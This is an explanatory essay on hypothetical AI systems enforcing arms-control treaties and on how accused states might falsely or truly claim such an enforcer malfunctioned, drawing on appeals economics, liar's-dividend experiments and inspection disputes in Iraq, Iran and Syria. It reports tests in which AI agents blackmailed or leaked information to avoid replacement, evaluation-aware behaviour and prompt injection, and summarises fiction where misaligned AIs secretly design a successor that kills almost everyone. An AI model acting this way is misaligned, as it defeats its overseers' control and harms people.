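# False claims that an AI treaty enforcer has malfunctioned

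## What an AI treaty enforcer would do and what a malfunction claim is

An AI treaty enforcer is an AI system that the parties to a treaty empower to find breaches and trigger sanctions. No such system exists. Rival powers have long had the problem that each may want a deal, but neither can count on the other to keep it. Inside a country, people can rely on contracts because the state punishes whoever breaks them. *freeing thucydides*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, observes that rival powers have never had a global institution they could trust with the hard power needed to hold them to their agreements, and proposes that powerful AI systems could enforce them.

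A state that such a system found in breach could easily respond that the system is faulty, biased or pursuing aims of its own. This claim would suit the state whether or not it was true, and sometimes it would be true.

### From evidence to sanction

An enforcer would take in evidence, compare it with the treaty, record a finding and trigger a sanction. Suppose a treaty caps the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model, that is, to adjust the model using large amounts of data. The enforcer finds that State A, which has joined the treaty, ran a hidden data centre above the cap.

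The treaty in this example is more realistic than the enforcer. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets thresholds for computing power and includes articles on revising them and on monitoring and enforcement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a group of states in limiting the size of AI training runs, but people rather than an AI system would make the decisions.

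Evidence against A might include satellite images, electricity records, chip sales and inspectors' reports, but little of it would show a training run directly. Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that compliance with such a treaty is hard to verify, particularly where benign AI work has to be distinguished from dangerous work. The chips in a data center could be training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions with a permitted one. The enforcer would have to infer which, and how much computing power was used.

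The enforcer would then have to interpret the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) sketches how a different kind of AI system might do this. That system looks for a provision that might apply and reasons through its plausible meanings. Where the text is unclear, it may consult the rulings of an arbitral body that the treaty designates. It then judges whether the likelihood of a breach falls within a range of acceptable legal risk, which the treaty or the arbitral body may have set. An enforcer could apply the same procedure to A's conduct. It would estimate the probability that A had breached the treaty and compare it with a cut-off that the parties would have had to agree on beforehand.

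The finding is the enforcer's recorded decision that a named state has breached the treaty. Others can later attempt a replay if the record preserves the inputs and the exact version of the system, but not if it preserves only the verdict. A replay means running the enforcer again on the recorded inputs to see whether it reaches the same finding.

People could impose the sanctions, or the sanctions could follow automatically. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes some automatic sanctions as ways the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction over which it has little control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host might seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Or a mechanism could lock or destroy key American assets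 if it detected a first strike. Patell and Guest call these ideas speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such a loss of sovereignty today. If the example used the first arrangement, the host country would cut A off from its chips as soon as the finding arrived. The design of the sanction affects how much damage an undetected defect can do, because locked chips can be unlocked if the finding turns out to be wrong, but destroyed chips can't be recovered.

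### What state A can say in reply

A can dispute the facts, for example by saying that the building houses a weather-forecasting centre or that the electricity records belong to the aluminium smelter next door. This reply challenges the evidence, but the enforcer may still have reasoned properly from what it received.

A can also accept the facts but dispute the interpretation of the treaty. Under the 2023 draft, the parties are expected to lower the thresholds over time as better algorithms make AI systems more powerful. If A began a training run under the old cap and finished it under a new one, the parties could disagree in good faith about which cap applies. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the customary rules of interpretation, terms take their ordinary meaning in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose, but competent lawyers who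 follow those rules could still reach different conclusions.

Or A can say that the enforcer is defective. Only this reply is a malfunction claim, meaning a state's assertion that a finding against it comes from a defect in the enforcer rather than from a breach. The alleged defect might be a plain software error, such as counting the same chips twice. It might be a bias against A, acquired from the training data or from the interests of whoever supplied the system. Or it might be misalignment, meaning that the enforcer pursues something other than applying the treaty as the parties agreed it.

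In practice the replies will overlap. An enforcer that reads one clause oddly in every case may be taking a defensible legal view, or it may have a defect. A has some reason to call it a defect, because an allegation that the enforcer is misaligned casts doubt on all its findings, including those against A's friends, while a dispute over one building or one clause affects little else.

A defect also has to be material, meaning that it could have changed the finding. Suppose the cap is 100 units of computing power and a bug made the enforcer double its estimate of what A used. If the enforcer reported 150 units, the corrected figure is 75, which is under the cap, so the bug is material. If it reported 1,000, the corrected figure is 500, which is still far over the cap, so the finding would stand even though A was telling the truth about the bug.

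A pretextual claim is a malfunction claim that a state makes to escape enforcement and would make whether or not it were true. Such a claim can still be correct. A's foreign ministry might draft its accusation before any engineer had opened the logs, and the engineers might then find the double counting. Because A would have made the claim either way, an outsider can't infer from the claim or from A's bad motive whether the enforcer failed. The outsider can find out only by examining the enforcer and its record.

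Whoever carries out that examination can make two kinds of error. Wrongful acceptance means upholding a malfunction claim when the finding was correct, and wrongful dismissal means rejecting one when a material defect existed. In another illustration with invented numbers, an enforcer issues 100 findings, of which 95 are correct and free of material defects and 5 are false because of a defect, and every accused state claims a malfunction. Without looking at any evidence, a reviewer who accepted every claim would release 95 violators, and one who rejected every claim would leave 5 innocent states under sanction.

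In an intermediate case, a bug could have changed the finding but did not, because A really did exceed the cap. Clearing A would then be a wrongful acceptance, and ignoring the bug would be a wrongful dismissal. The sensible course is to correct the bug and decide the case again.

The review body is the independent group that examines a malfunction claim. It is vulnerable to capture, which means that a party with a stake in its conclusions controls them. That party could be A, a rival of A, or the company that built the enforcer, which has an interest in a finding that the enforcer did not fail.

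### How the nearest proposals differ

Maas and Olasunkanmi propose something related to an enforcer but designed differently. They want states to deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that follow their government's instructions unless an instruction would breach a designated treaty. If A's agents had worked like this, they would have refused to schedule the training run in the hidden data centre, and nobody would have needed to accuse A of anything. The constraint acts before a breach and on a state's own machines. Maas and Olasunkanmi say explicitly that an agent's reading of the treaty is an internal check on its behaviour and does not bind third parties, whereas an enforcer's finding has to carry weight against a state that rejects it.

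That difference changes who has cause to complain. A treaty-following agent that misreads the treaty may lose its own government a permitted action or make it responsible for a forbidden one, whereas an enforcer's misreading harms a state that may have had no part in running it. Treaty-following agents would still leave room for disputes. Maas and Olasunkanmi foresee agents straining the text in favour of the government they serve, leaving the treaty parties in conflict over opposite readings. The two are more hopeful about the scheme if independent human experts keep the final say on interpretation.

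The fictional scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, goes further. In one of its two endings, the race between the United States and China continues, and in 2029 the two countries' AI systems propose a settlement. A jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both, and is supposedly built to help both countries flourish. The United States replaces its old system under international monitoring. But the systems that designed Consensus-1 were misaligned and built it to pursue a compromise between their own distorted values, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

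In that story, Consensus-1 serves more to replace two rival systems than to judge treaty breaches. Another passage in *AI 2027* is closer to the data-centre example. It imagines a superintelligence that both sides have bound to obey an agreed treaty. Once most of a country's computing infrastructure ran this system, that infrastructure would find and expose any data centres the country had hidden. *AI 2027* says that the necessary alignment is impossible today, and that each side would still have to check that the other was really switching to the new system.

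*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, reuses the name Consensus-1 for a system much more like an enforcer. Three AI systems design it to enforce an arms control treaty on AI, and it comes to run on most of the world's AI chips. They also design it to uphold a private bargain that divides outer space among the three of them, which only the highest levels of the American government know about. Consensus-1 still turns out to be an impartial arbiter.

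To test the definitions, suppose this second Consensus-1 had found China in breach, and China had replied that the enforcer was serving a hidden purpose. China would have been right, since the parties never agreed to the bargain over space. But the finding could still have been sound. After proving misalignment, a review body would still have to determine whether the hidden purpose could have affected that particular decision.

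In the same scenario, a true accusation looks like a pretext. The American government shuts down an AI system called Agent-4 after tests suggest that it is more likely than not misaligned, which it is. China's own misaligned AI is quietly steering Chinese experts, who lean towards the view that Washington condemned Agent-4 because it would not serve American ambitions. More than a dozen governments later start using Agent-4. This is a story and doesn't show how often such things would happen, but it is plausible enough that an accuser's interest in a charge would give everyone else a reason not to examine it.

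### Why a malfunction claim would be believable

A state claiming that an enforcer had malfunctioned could point to known problems with other AI systems. Maas and Olasunkanmi recount tests in which leading AI agents resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement or a change in their assigned goal, often against direct commands. They also describe systems that behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, and attacks in which an outsider takes over an agent by planting instructions in the material it reads. An enforcer would read a lot of material from states with an interest in the outcome. Its explanations might not reveal how it reached a finding. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that AI models could correctly describe the method for identifying customary international law and give plausible answers, but had not used that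 method to reach them. Most of this evidence concerns general-purpose systems, some of it comes from staged tests, and a developer could presumably build an enforcer with more care. Still, other governments would have to examine A's claim before they could reasonably dismiss it, although the evidence does not show that the finding against A was wrong.

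## What a false accusation gains and what could make it costly

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows that other governments can learn little from a malfunction claim alone.

In an example with invented numbers, an enforcer has issued 1,000 findings, and 20 of them (2%) rest on a material defect. For simplicity, those 20 findings name innocent states and the other 980 name guilty ones. Every wronged state complains, and so do 90% of the guilty states, which adds 882 complaints. The review body then has 902 complaints, of which 20 are correct. The chance that any one complaint points to a material defect is therefore about 2.2%, compared with 2% for any one finding before anyone complained.

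If only 20% of the guilty states complain, they file 196 complaints, and the chance of a defect after a complaint rises to 20 in 216, or about 9.3%. The enforcer is as reliable as before, and the chance rises only because fewer guilty states complain.

In general, the odds of a defect after a complaint equal the odds before it multiplied by w/g, where w is the share of wronged states that complain and g is the share of guilty states that do. The multiplier is about 1.1 in the first case and 5 in the second. For a complaint to make a defect as likely as not, g would have to fall to about 2%. No deterrent is likely to work that well, so the review body would always have to look at the evidence. Deterrence would still help, because the same staff could spend about four times as long on each complaint if there were 216 instead of 902.

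A poorly designed deterrent could make things worse, though. Suppose it left only 20% of guilty states complaining but also frightened off 60% of the wronged ones. The chance that a complaint reflected a real defect would be only about 3.9%, and 12 of the 20 wronged states would stay quiet.

### When a claim pays

A deterrent that discourages only the guilty has to exploit some difference between what guilty and wronged states expect from a review. On average, a state gains from making a malfunction claim when

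qV + D > K + (1 − q)B

Here q is the chance that the claim succeeds, and V is the value of escaping the sanctions. D is the value of the delay, which will be small if the sanctions stay in force during the review. K is the cost of making the claim, including lawyers, engineers and diplomatic goodwill. B is a challenge bond, a stake that the state puts up when it files the claim and loses if the claim fails. Similarly, a coach in American football who challenges a referee's call loses a timeout if the challenge fails.

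Suppose V is 100, D is 10 and K is 2. Without a bond, even a state with no chance of winning gains 8, because the delay is worth 10 and the claim costs 2. To deter a state whose chance of winning is q, the bond has to exceed (qV + D − K)/(1 − q). If the review is fairly accurate, a guilty state might have a 5% chance of winning and a wronged state an 80% chance. The guilty state then breaks even at a bond of 13/0.95, or about 14, and the wronged state at 88/0.2, or 440. A bond between those two figures would deter the guilty state but not the wronged one.

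With a less accurate review, the range shrinks quickly. The table uses the same invented values of V, D and K.

| Guilty state's chance of success | Wronged state's chance of success | Bonds that deter only the guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | about 14 to 440 |
| 20% | 70% | 35 to 260 |
| 40% | 50% | 80 to 116 |
| 50% | 50% | none |

The guilty state's chance of success is the rate at which the review body accepts false claims, and the wronged state's chance of failure is the rate at which the body dismisses true ones. A bond therefore works only as well as the reviewers can tell a real defect from an invented one.

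The 80-to-116 range is also hard to hit because nobody knows exactly how much a particular state values escape. If the treaty set the bond at 100, a guilty state that valued escape at 150 would file anyway, since it breaks even at about 113. A wronged state that valued escape at 80 would stay silent, since it breaks even at 96. Under the accurate review, a bond of 50 would leave much more room for error. A guilty state would file only if it valued escape at more than about 790, while a wronged state would file if it valued escape at more than 2.5.

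A good reason to set the bond near the bottom of the range is that, even with the accurate review, one wronged state in five loses its case and its bond. Wronged states therefore lose an average of 4 each if the bond is 20, and 80 if it is 400.

The economics of court appeals supports the same reasoning. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argued that appeals let society use what litigants know about mistaken decisions, and do so cheaply because the higher court hears only some of the cases. Shavell (1996), in a footnote to *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, explained that this requires an appeal to be worth more to a litigant when the first court erred than when it did not. If every loser would otherwise appeal, a suitable fee deters all but those who were wrongly treated. If appeals are too expensive even for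 them, a suitable subsidy leads them, and only them, to appeal.

A fee differs from a bond in that winners pay it too. With the invented numbers above, the fee would have to lie between 13 and 88 under the accurate review and between 48 and 58 under the poor one, which leaves less room for error than a bond does.

Shavell's argument depends on litigants having some idea whether the decision was wrong. A government usually knows whether it carried out a hidden training run, although it may not know what one of its companies or a branch of its military has done. The government is much less likely to know what went wrong inside the enforcer. An innocent state may be certain that the finding is false but unable to point to a defect. This lowers its chance of success and so reduces the bond it is willing to risk.

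If bonds did keep most guilty states away, reviewers would be tempted to treat the filing of a claim as evidence that it was true. The legal scholar Edward Schwartz had criticised Shavell for assuming that appeal judges draw no such inference. Shavell replied that the civil procedure teachers he had asked thought it would be unseemly, and perhaps an error in itself, for a judge to cite the fact of an appeal as a reason for the decision. A review body would have a practical reason to avoid the inference too. If it believed states because they had posted a bond, guilty states would be more likely to succeed and the bond would stop deterring them.

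A preliminary screening could partly replace a bond. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) uses a simplified model to argue that the right procedure depends on the appellant's initial likelihood of success. Below a threshold, there should be no appeal. In a middle range, the court should first decide whether to hear the case, and above that range the appeal should go ahead directly. For malfunction claims, screening would help mainly by shortening the delay a hopeless claim can cause. If it cut D from 10 to 1 in the illustration, the smallest bond that deters a guilty state with a 5% chance of success would fall from about 14 to about 4. But a quick review may miss a defect that shows up only in detailed testing, so the screening should probably reject only claims that would fail even if everything the state alleged were true.

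### Whether audiences believe the accusation

A state may gain from a claim that the review body rejects, as long as voters at home or governments abroad believe it. The inequality leaves out this political gain. If the gain is worth 20, another invented number, the smallest useful bond under the accurate review rises from about 14 to about 35. The state can also get this gain without filing a claim, by making the accusation at a press conference, where no bond applies.

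Researchers have studied a similar tactic among politicians. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what a liar gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. The theory, according to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, is that false claims that real content is AI-generated become more persuasive as people learn how realistic deepfakes have become. Publicity about AI failures could likewise make an accused state's false claim that the enforcer malfunctioned more persuasive.

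In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the idea in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a real story about one of four politicians making an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no reply from the politician, while others saw the politician falsely claim that the story was misinformation. In one version of the claim, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents. Among participants who read the story, the first version raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21, which the researchers called meaningful for a single statement. In the first experiment, the share who said they would not support the politician fell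 from about 44% to between 32% and 34%.

The claims mostly failed when the evidence was on video. Only one of four comparisons showed a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, for the version of the claim that blamed opponents. An enforcer's case against State A would rest on inference, so it would usually be more vulnerable to such claims, as the written stories were.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Schiff and colleagues found that claiming misinformation beat an apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but its advantage over a plain denial was only 0.06 and not statistically significant. So a state might do nearly as well by denying the violation as by accusing the enforcer. The effect on belief was also unclear. In the last experiment, the share who believed that the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%, but the earlier experiments gave mixed or null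 results. Some participants may have warmed to the politician for fighting back without believing the defence.

A smaller, more recent experiment suggests that false denials may soon work even against video evidence. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) ran an online German-language study with 182 participants, most of them students. Each participant watched a genuine video of one of two American politicians slurring their speech, then read either a false claim that the video was a deepfake or an apology. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians averaged 4.4 and 4.1 after the false claim and about 3.0 after the apology. Participants who read the claim were also more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the video. The study had no group that read neither, so part of the gap may come from harm done by the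 apology, which confirmed that the politician was drunk at work.

Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) report in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of their book on the subject, that citizens adjust their opinions of international organisations when elites praise or criticise those organisations in public. In an experiment in January 2015, they showed short statements about bodies such as the United Nations and the World Trade Organization to participants drawn from 9,673 people in Britain, Germany and the United States. Negative statements lowered confidence in the organisations by about 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and positive ones raised it by about 0.24. Praise from the organisations themselves had no statistically significant effect. Criticism from national governments had a significant effect only on people who identified with a party in government.

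Another group of political scientists tested something closer to A's situation. In September and October 2020, they asked about 12,000 people in six EU countries to imagine that the EU had accused their country of breaking its rules on democracy and the rule of law. When their government replied by accusing the EU of illegitimate interference, support for sanctions fell by about 0.1 on a six-point scale. The fall was not statistically significant when the EU's accusation rested on a complaint by the country's citizens or an assessment by independent experts. In Hungary and Poland the government's reply had no significant effect, perhaps because people there had already heard it so often.

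*International sanctions and domestic backlash* (2025), a study of EU sanctions in Hungary, Poland and Bulgaria, adds that the choice of spokesman matters. In the experiments it reports, fair procedure increased support for sanctions, but so did presenting them as a defence of the rule of law and winning the backing of the domestic opposition.

None of these experiments involved an AI enforcer. They mostly measured what people thought just after reading one or two statements, while foreign governments would also have intelligence services and alliances to guide them. The effects are small, but a government can repeat an accusation for months, and nobody has measured the effect of that in a case like A's. The results do suggest that the enforcer's operator would be a poor advocate for it. A prompt, public verdict from independent experts would probably do more to counter the accusation. Schiff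 and her co-authors found in a further experiment that fact-checking could eliminate the liar's dividend, which is encouraging if the review body can publish its reasons before opinion settles.

### States that cannot pay and states that will not

The most serious objection to bonds is that they would silence poor states, because a given sum of money is a far greater burden on a small economy than on a large one. To illustrate with the accurate review, suppose the treaty sets one fixed sum, which costs a middle-sized state the equivalent of 50. If the burden is ten times as great for a poor state, the bond costs it 500. That is above the 440 at which a wronged state gives up, so the bond would keep the poor state from making even a true claim. If the burden is a tenth as great for a superpower, the bond costs it 5, which is below the 14 needed to deter a guilty state from making a false claim.

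Scaling the bond to national income would remove most of the unfairness. The United Nations already does something similar when it divides its regular budget among members according to their capacity to pay. But income is only a rough guide to what a state would gain by cheating. A small country that hosts a forbidden data centre for a wealthy company might value escaping enforcement far more than any bond based on its own economy. A rich ally could also post the bond for a poor state. This would help if the poor state had a good case, but it would also let the ally pay for pretextual claims against an enforcer it disliked.

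Scaling the bond does not reduce K. A state that has to hire engineers to search the enforcer's logs pays them whether it wins or loses, and for a poor state this expense could be a bigger obstacle than the bond. The treaty could apply Shavell's subsidy by paying for a basic technical examination in every case, or by refunding the costs of a state that wins. A refund alone would not help a state that couldn't raise the money upfront, so paying for the examination seems better.

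Powerful states pose the opposite problem. They could refuse to pay, and no one could force a nuclear power to hand over the money. The treaty could therefore require every party to deposit its bond when it joins, while it still wants something from the others and doesn't know whether it will ever be accused. If a state later lost its bond, the review body would already have access to the money. The deposit could also be something other than money. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States might keep AI chips in a jurisdiction over which it has little control. Those chips could serve as a deposit if the host could withhold some of them after a failed claim.

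Deposits held in advance also have drawbacks. A large one might put states off joining. Whoever holds the deposits would have power over every party and would be worth bribing. A powerful state that lost its deposit might decline to provide another, and the treaty would have to specify what happens to that state's next claim. Refusing to hear the claim would punish the state, but it could also leave in place a real defect that produces false findings against others. It would be safer to let the review body investigate on its own initiative or at another party's request, and to require a deposit only if the accused state wants the right to insist on a review.

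The treaty could also discourage pretextual claims without collecting anything, by reducing the sanctions on a state that promptly admits a breach. A state that contested the finding and lost would face the full penalty. If admission halved the sanctions in the illustration, it would be worth 50 to the accused. Under the accurate review, contesting is worth 13 to a guilty state and 88 to a wronged one after the costs of the claim, so the guilty state would confess and the wronged one would contest. The discount would also give states some reason to admit a breach in public, which the American experiments suggest is otherwise a poor strategy. But if the review gave a wronged state only a 40% chance of winning, contesting would be worth 48, and the state would do better to confess falsely. The discount should therefore be modest unless the review has proved accurate.

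None of this would influence a state that ignores both the finding and the review. A bond, whatever its size, can only influence a state that still wants the other states to accept its explanation. It would not affect a great power that has decided it can tolerate the sanctions or that nobody will dare to impose them.

### Faults that the accused state caused

A bond discourages claims that are likely to fail, but some guilty states could make a claim that is likely to succeed. Suppose A carries out a forbidden training run and either corrupts the electricity records it sends to the enforcer or hides instructions in a document the enforcer will read. When the enforcer finds A in breach, the finding is correct, but A can point to a real fault in how the enforcer reached it. If that raises A's chance of success from 5% to 80%, a bond below 440 no longer deters A.

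A treaty would need a rule that a state may not rely on a fault it caused. There is a precedent in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which doesn't let a state escape a treaty by claiming that it has become impossible to perform if the state caused the impossibility by breaching an obligation to another party.

The rule should not let a false finding stand. If a clerk in A's energy ministry enters a figure in the wrong unit, and the enforcer therefore reports a data centre that does not exist, A caused the fault, but sanctioning it for a breach would be absurd. The review body should correct the figure and decide the case again, and perhaps charge A for the extra work. If A sabotaged the inputs deliberately, the review body should still rebuild them if it can, but A should pay a separate penalty for the tampering. If A has destroyed the only reliable records, it should not benefit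 from their loss.

The rule would need careful wording, because most parties to such a treaty would probably have contributed something to the enforcer. A might have supplied training data, or lent engineers who wrote part of the code. If the rule covered every fault to which a state had contributed, the states that had done most to build the system would have the least right to complain about it. It would be better to limit the rule to faults that a state introduced knowingly or by breaking a treaty duty, such as the duty to send accurate records. The treaty could also require a state to report any defect as soon as it learns of one. Otherwise A could discover a bug, say nothing while the enforcer investigated its rivals, and use the bug as a defence later.

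Rivals could also abuse the rule. If a hostile state planted a corrupted file and left traces that pointed to A, A could lose its defence because of a fault it did not cause. Investigators often struggle to determine who carried out a cyberattack, and a state with a capable intelligence service would know how to mislead them. So the review body should not infer that A caused a fault merely because A benefited from it. It would need evidence of when the records changed and who had access to them, and it should decide separately whether the fault could have altered the finding.

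## How past accusations against inspectors and tribunals turned out

Governments have often accused human inspectors of spying, sloppy methods or serving a rival. No AI system decided any of the cases below, but the states accused of violations had much the same incentives as State A would have. In the older disputes, enough evidence has come out to compare the government's accusation with what happened. Whether an accusation was true is separate from whether the finding was wrong.

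### Iraq and the UNSCOM inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find them and supervise their destruction. The inspectors soon established that Iraq was making false declarations. For years Iraq denied having made biological weapons, while UNSCOM gathered evidence that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents. The following month Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected. Iraq then admitted that it had also loaded the agents into bombs and missile warheads.

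Iraq said the inspectors were spies. In autumn 1997 it ordered the Americans among them to leave, and in January 1998 it blocked a team led by Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer. The charge was convenient for a government that had been hiding documents from the inspectors. It was also plausible, because UNSCOM borrowed many of its inspectors from national governments and relied on an American spy plane for aerial photographs.

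No independent body seems to have investigated the charge. Most of what is known comes from journalists and from Ritter, who resigned in August 1998 and wrote a book about his work. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the *Washington Post*, citing American officials and documents, that US intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras. He reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM as cover to listen to the Iraqi military for three years, without telling UNSCOM's leaders. Ritter said UNSCOM itself had also intercepted Iraqi communications, with American, British and Israeli help, to learn how Iraq was hiding material.

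So Iraq's charge was largely true, but the spying doesn't explain UNSCOM's findings. Iraq had confirmed its biological weapons programme, and inspectors had supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions.

UNSCOM did mistakenly suspect in the late 1990s that Iraq was still holding weapons back. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The mistake seems to have had little to do with espionage. Iraq had destroyed the weapons in secret and then failed to convince anyone that it had. A reviewer who dismissed UNSCOM's suspicions because of the spying would have been partly right, but for a bad reason.

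The true accusation also set back inspections. UNSCOM withdrew in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and UN inspectors did not resume the search for weapons until November 2002. By then the Security Council had replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose inspectors worked for the UN. Its chairman, Hans Blix, dealt with the actual fault by insisting that governments could give the commission intelligence but should get none in return.

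### Iran's imported centrifuge parts

In 2003 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, wiped surfaces at Iran's pilot enrichment plant in Natanz with cotton cloths. Laboratories found particles of highly enriched uranium on the cloths. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons need a far higher proportion than most power stations do. Iran had told the IAEA that it had not enriched any uranium. Inspectors later found more particles at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran.

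Iran did not dispute the laboratory results. It said that it had bought second-hand parts abroad, through middlemen, for its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), and that the particles had arrived on those parts. If so, the measurements were right but the suspicion of secret enrichment was mistaken.

There were good reasons to doubt this. Iran had previously described its centrifuge programme as home-grown. It had refused to let inspectors take samples at Kalaye that spring, and when they got in that August, they noticed considerable renovations. In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas, which it had earlier denied.

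But the explanation could be tested, because if it was correct, other parts from the same supplier should carry similar particles. The supplier was a smuggling network run from Pakistan by the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan. In 2005 Pakistan sent centrifuge components to Vienna, where the IAEA sampled them. That September the IAEA reported that the results tended, on balance, to support Iran's account of where most of the highly enriched uranium came from. It could not reach a firm conclusion about all of the contamination, particularly the less enriched uranium.

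Three weeks later, the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, the treaty that requires it to declare its nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. Inspectors belong to the IAEA's secretariat, a technical staff under a Director General that gathers evidence and reports on it. The Board's 35 member states vote on how to respond to those reports. The Board based its 2005 finding on a long list of undeclared activities, many of which Iran had by then admitted, so Iran had broken its agreement even though it had probably told the truth about most of the particles.

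The test took about two years, mainly because another government held the parts and had embarrassing reasons to keep them. An accused state may therefore be unable to prove an explanation that is correct.

### Syria, the vetoes and the Douma inspectors

In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) together with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons. An OPCW fact-finding mission would establish whether an attack had involved such weapons, and the JIM would identify who was responsible. In October 2017 the JIM reported it was confident that the Syrian government had released sarin, a nerve agent, in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. The same report blamed the Islamic State group for a mustard gas attack elsewhere.

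Syria and Russia criticized the JIM's methods. They pointed out that its investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun, which armed opposition groups controlled, and had relied on samples and witnesses from that area. The investigators had visited the Syrian airbase from which the aircraft had supposedly taken off, but had taken no samples there. Russia also suggested that opponents of the government had staged the attack.

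Some of this was correct, and the JIM had said so itself. It had not visited the town, for security reasons. It had also reported that hospital records listed 57 patients as admitted before the attack, and that it had not investigated whether this was due to staging or to poor record-keeping in the chaos.

The chemical evidence was harder to dismiss. Sarin contains impurities that depend on how its ingredients were made, and those in the samples from Khan Shaykhun matched an ingredient from Syria's former stockpile. Samples that the Syrian government itself handed over from the site also tested positive for sarin. These findings weaken the objection that the government's enemies had contaminated the evidence, though they do not prove who released the sarin.

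These objections went to the Security Council, where Syria's ally Russia had a veto, and no neutral body examined them. Russia blocked an extension of the JIM's mandate on 24 October, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun came out, saying that the Council should read the report first. After reading it, Russia vetoed two more drafts, on 16 and 17 November, and the mandate lapsed. Russia had supported a rival text that would have extended the mandate but required the JIM to redo the Khan Shaykhun investigation, and only four of the Council's fifteen members voted for it. The request for a site visit was reasonable, but ending the JIM's mandate made a visit less likely.

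In June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation assign responsibility for chemical attacks itself, and it set up a new team to do so. This allowed the majority, which favoured sanctions, to get round Russia's veto in the UN Security Council, and Russia could complain that its opponents had moved the judgement to a forum where it had no veto.

The dispute over Douma was different because some of the accusers came from inside the OPCW. Dozens of people died in Douma, a town near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. Then an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, leaked. He had concluded that the two gas cylinders at the scene had more probably been placed there by hand than dropped from an aircraft. A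 second former inspector complained that managers had removed important doubts from an early draft of the mission's report.

Henderson and his colleague had no obvious stake in clearing Syria, and they knew the subject. The OPCW's first formal response was an inquiry into the leak. The inquiry reported in February 2020 that both men had breached confidentiality. The Director-General said they had played limited roles and lacked much of the later evidence. All of this may have been true, but it could not show whether Henderson's engineering analysis was correct.

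The OPCW's new team did address the engineering. It commissioned further studies, considered whether someone had staged the scene, and reported in January 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people it could identify. That report is much better evidence than the inquiry into the leak. But the team was part of the organisation whose work was in dispute, and it reported almost four years after the original finding. Russia rejected its conclusion. The OPCW would probably have had an easier time if it had published the dissenting assessment in 2019 with a detailed technical reply.

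### Iran and the IAEA since 2025

The IAEA first investigated Iran's covert nuclear activities from 2002 to 2015, according to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025). The agency paused while a nuclear deal with six world powers was in effect and began another major investigation in 2019. In November 2024 its Board asked the Director General, Rafael Grossi, for a full assessment.

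In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), delivered on 31 May, Grossi concluded that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for undeclared nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. He assessed that the three places had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, but reported no credible indications that Iran was running such a programme in 2025. On 12 June the Board voted by 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in.

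Iran had sent its reply before the vote. In *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), its diplomats said that Grossi had relied on documents Israel had fabricated, and that a state which sabotaged Iran's facilities and killed its scientists was not a credible source. They objected that the report contained allegations the IAEA had never put to Iran, such as the presence of cylinders for uranium gas at Varamin. They said that the Board had closed the whole file in December 2015. They also accused Britain, France, Germany and the United States of pushing the request for the report through the Board for political reasons.

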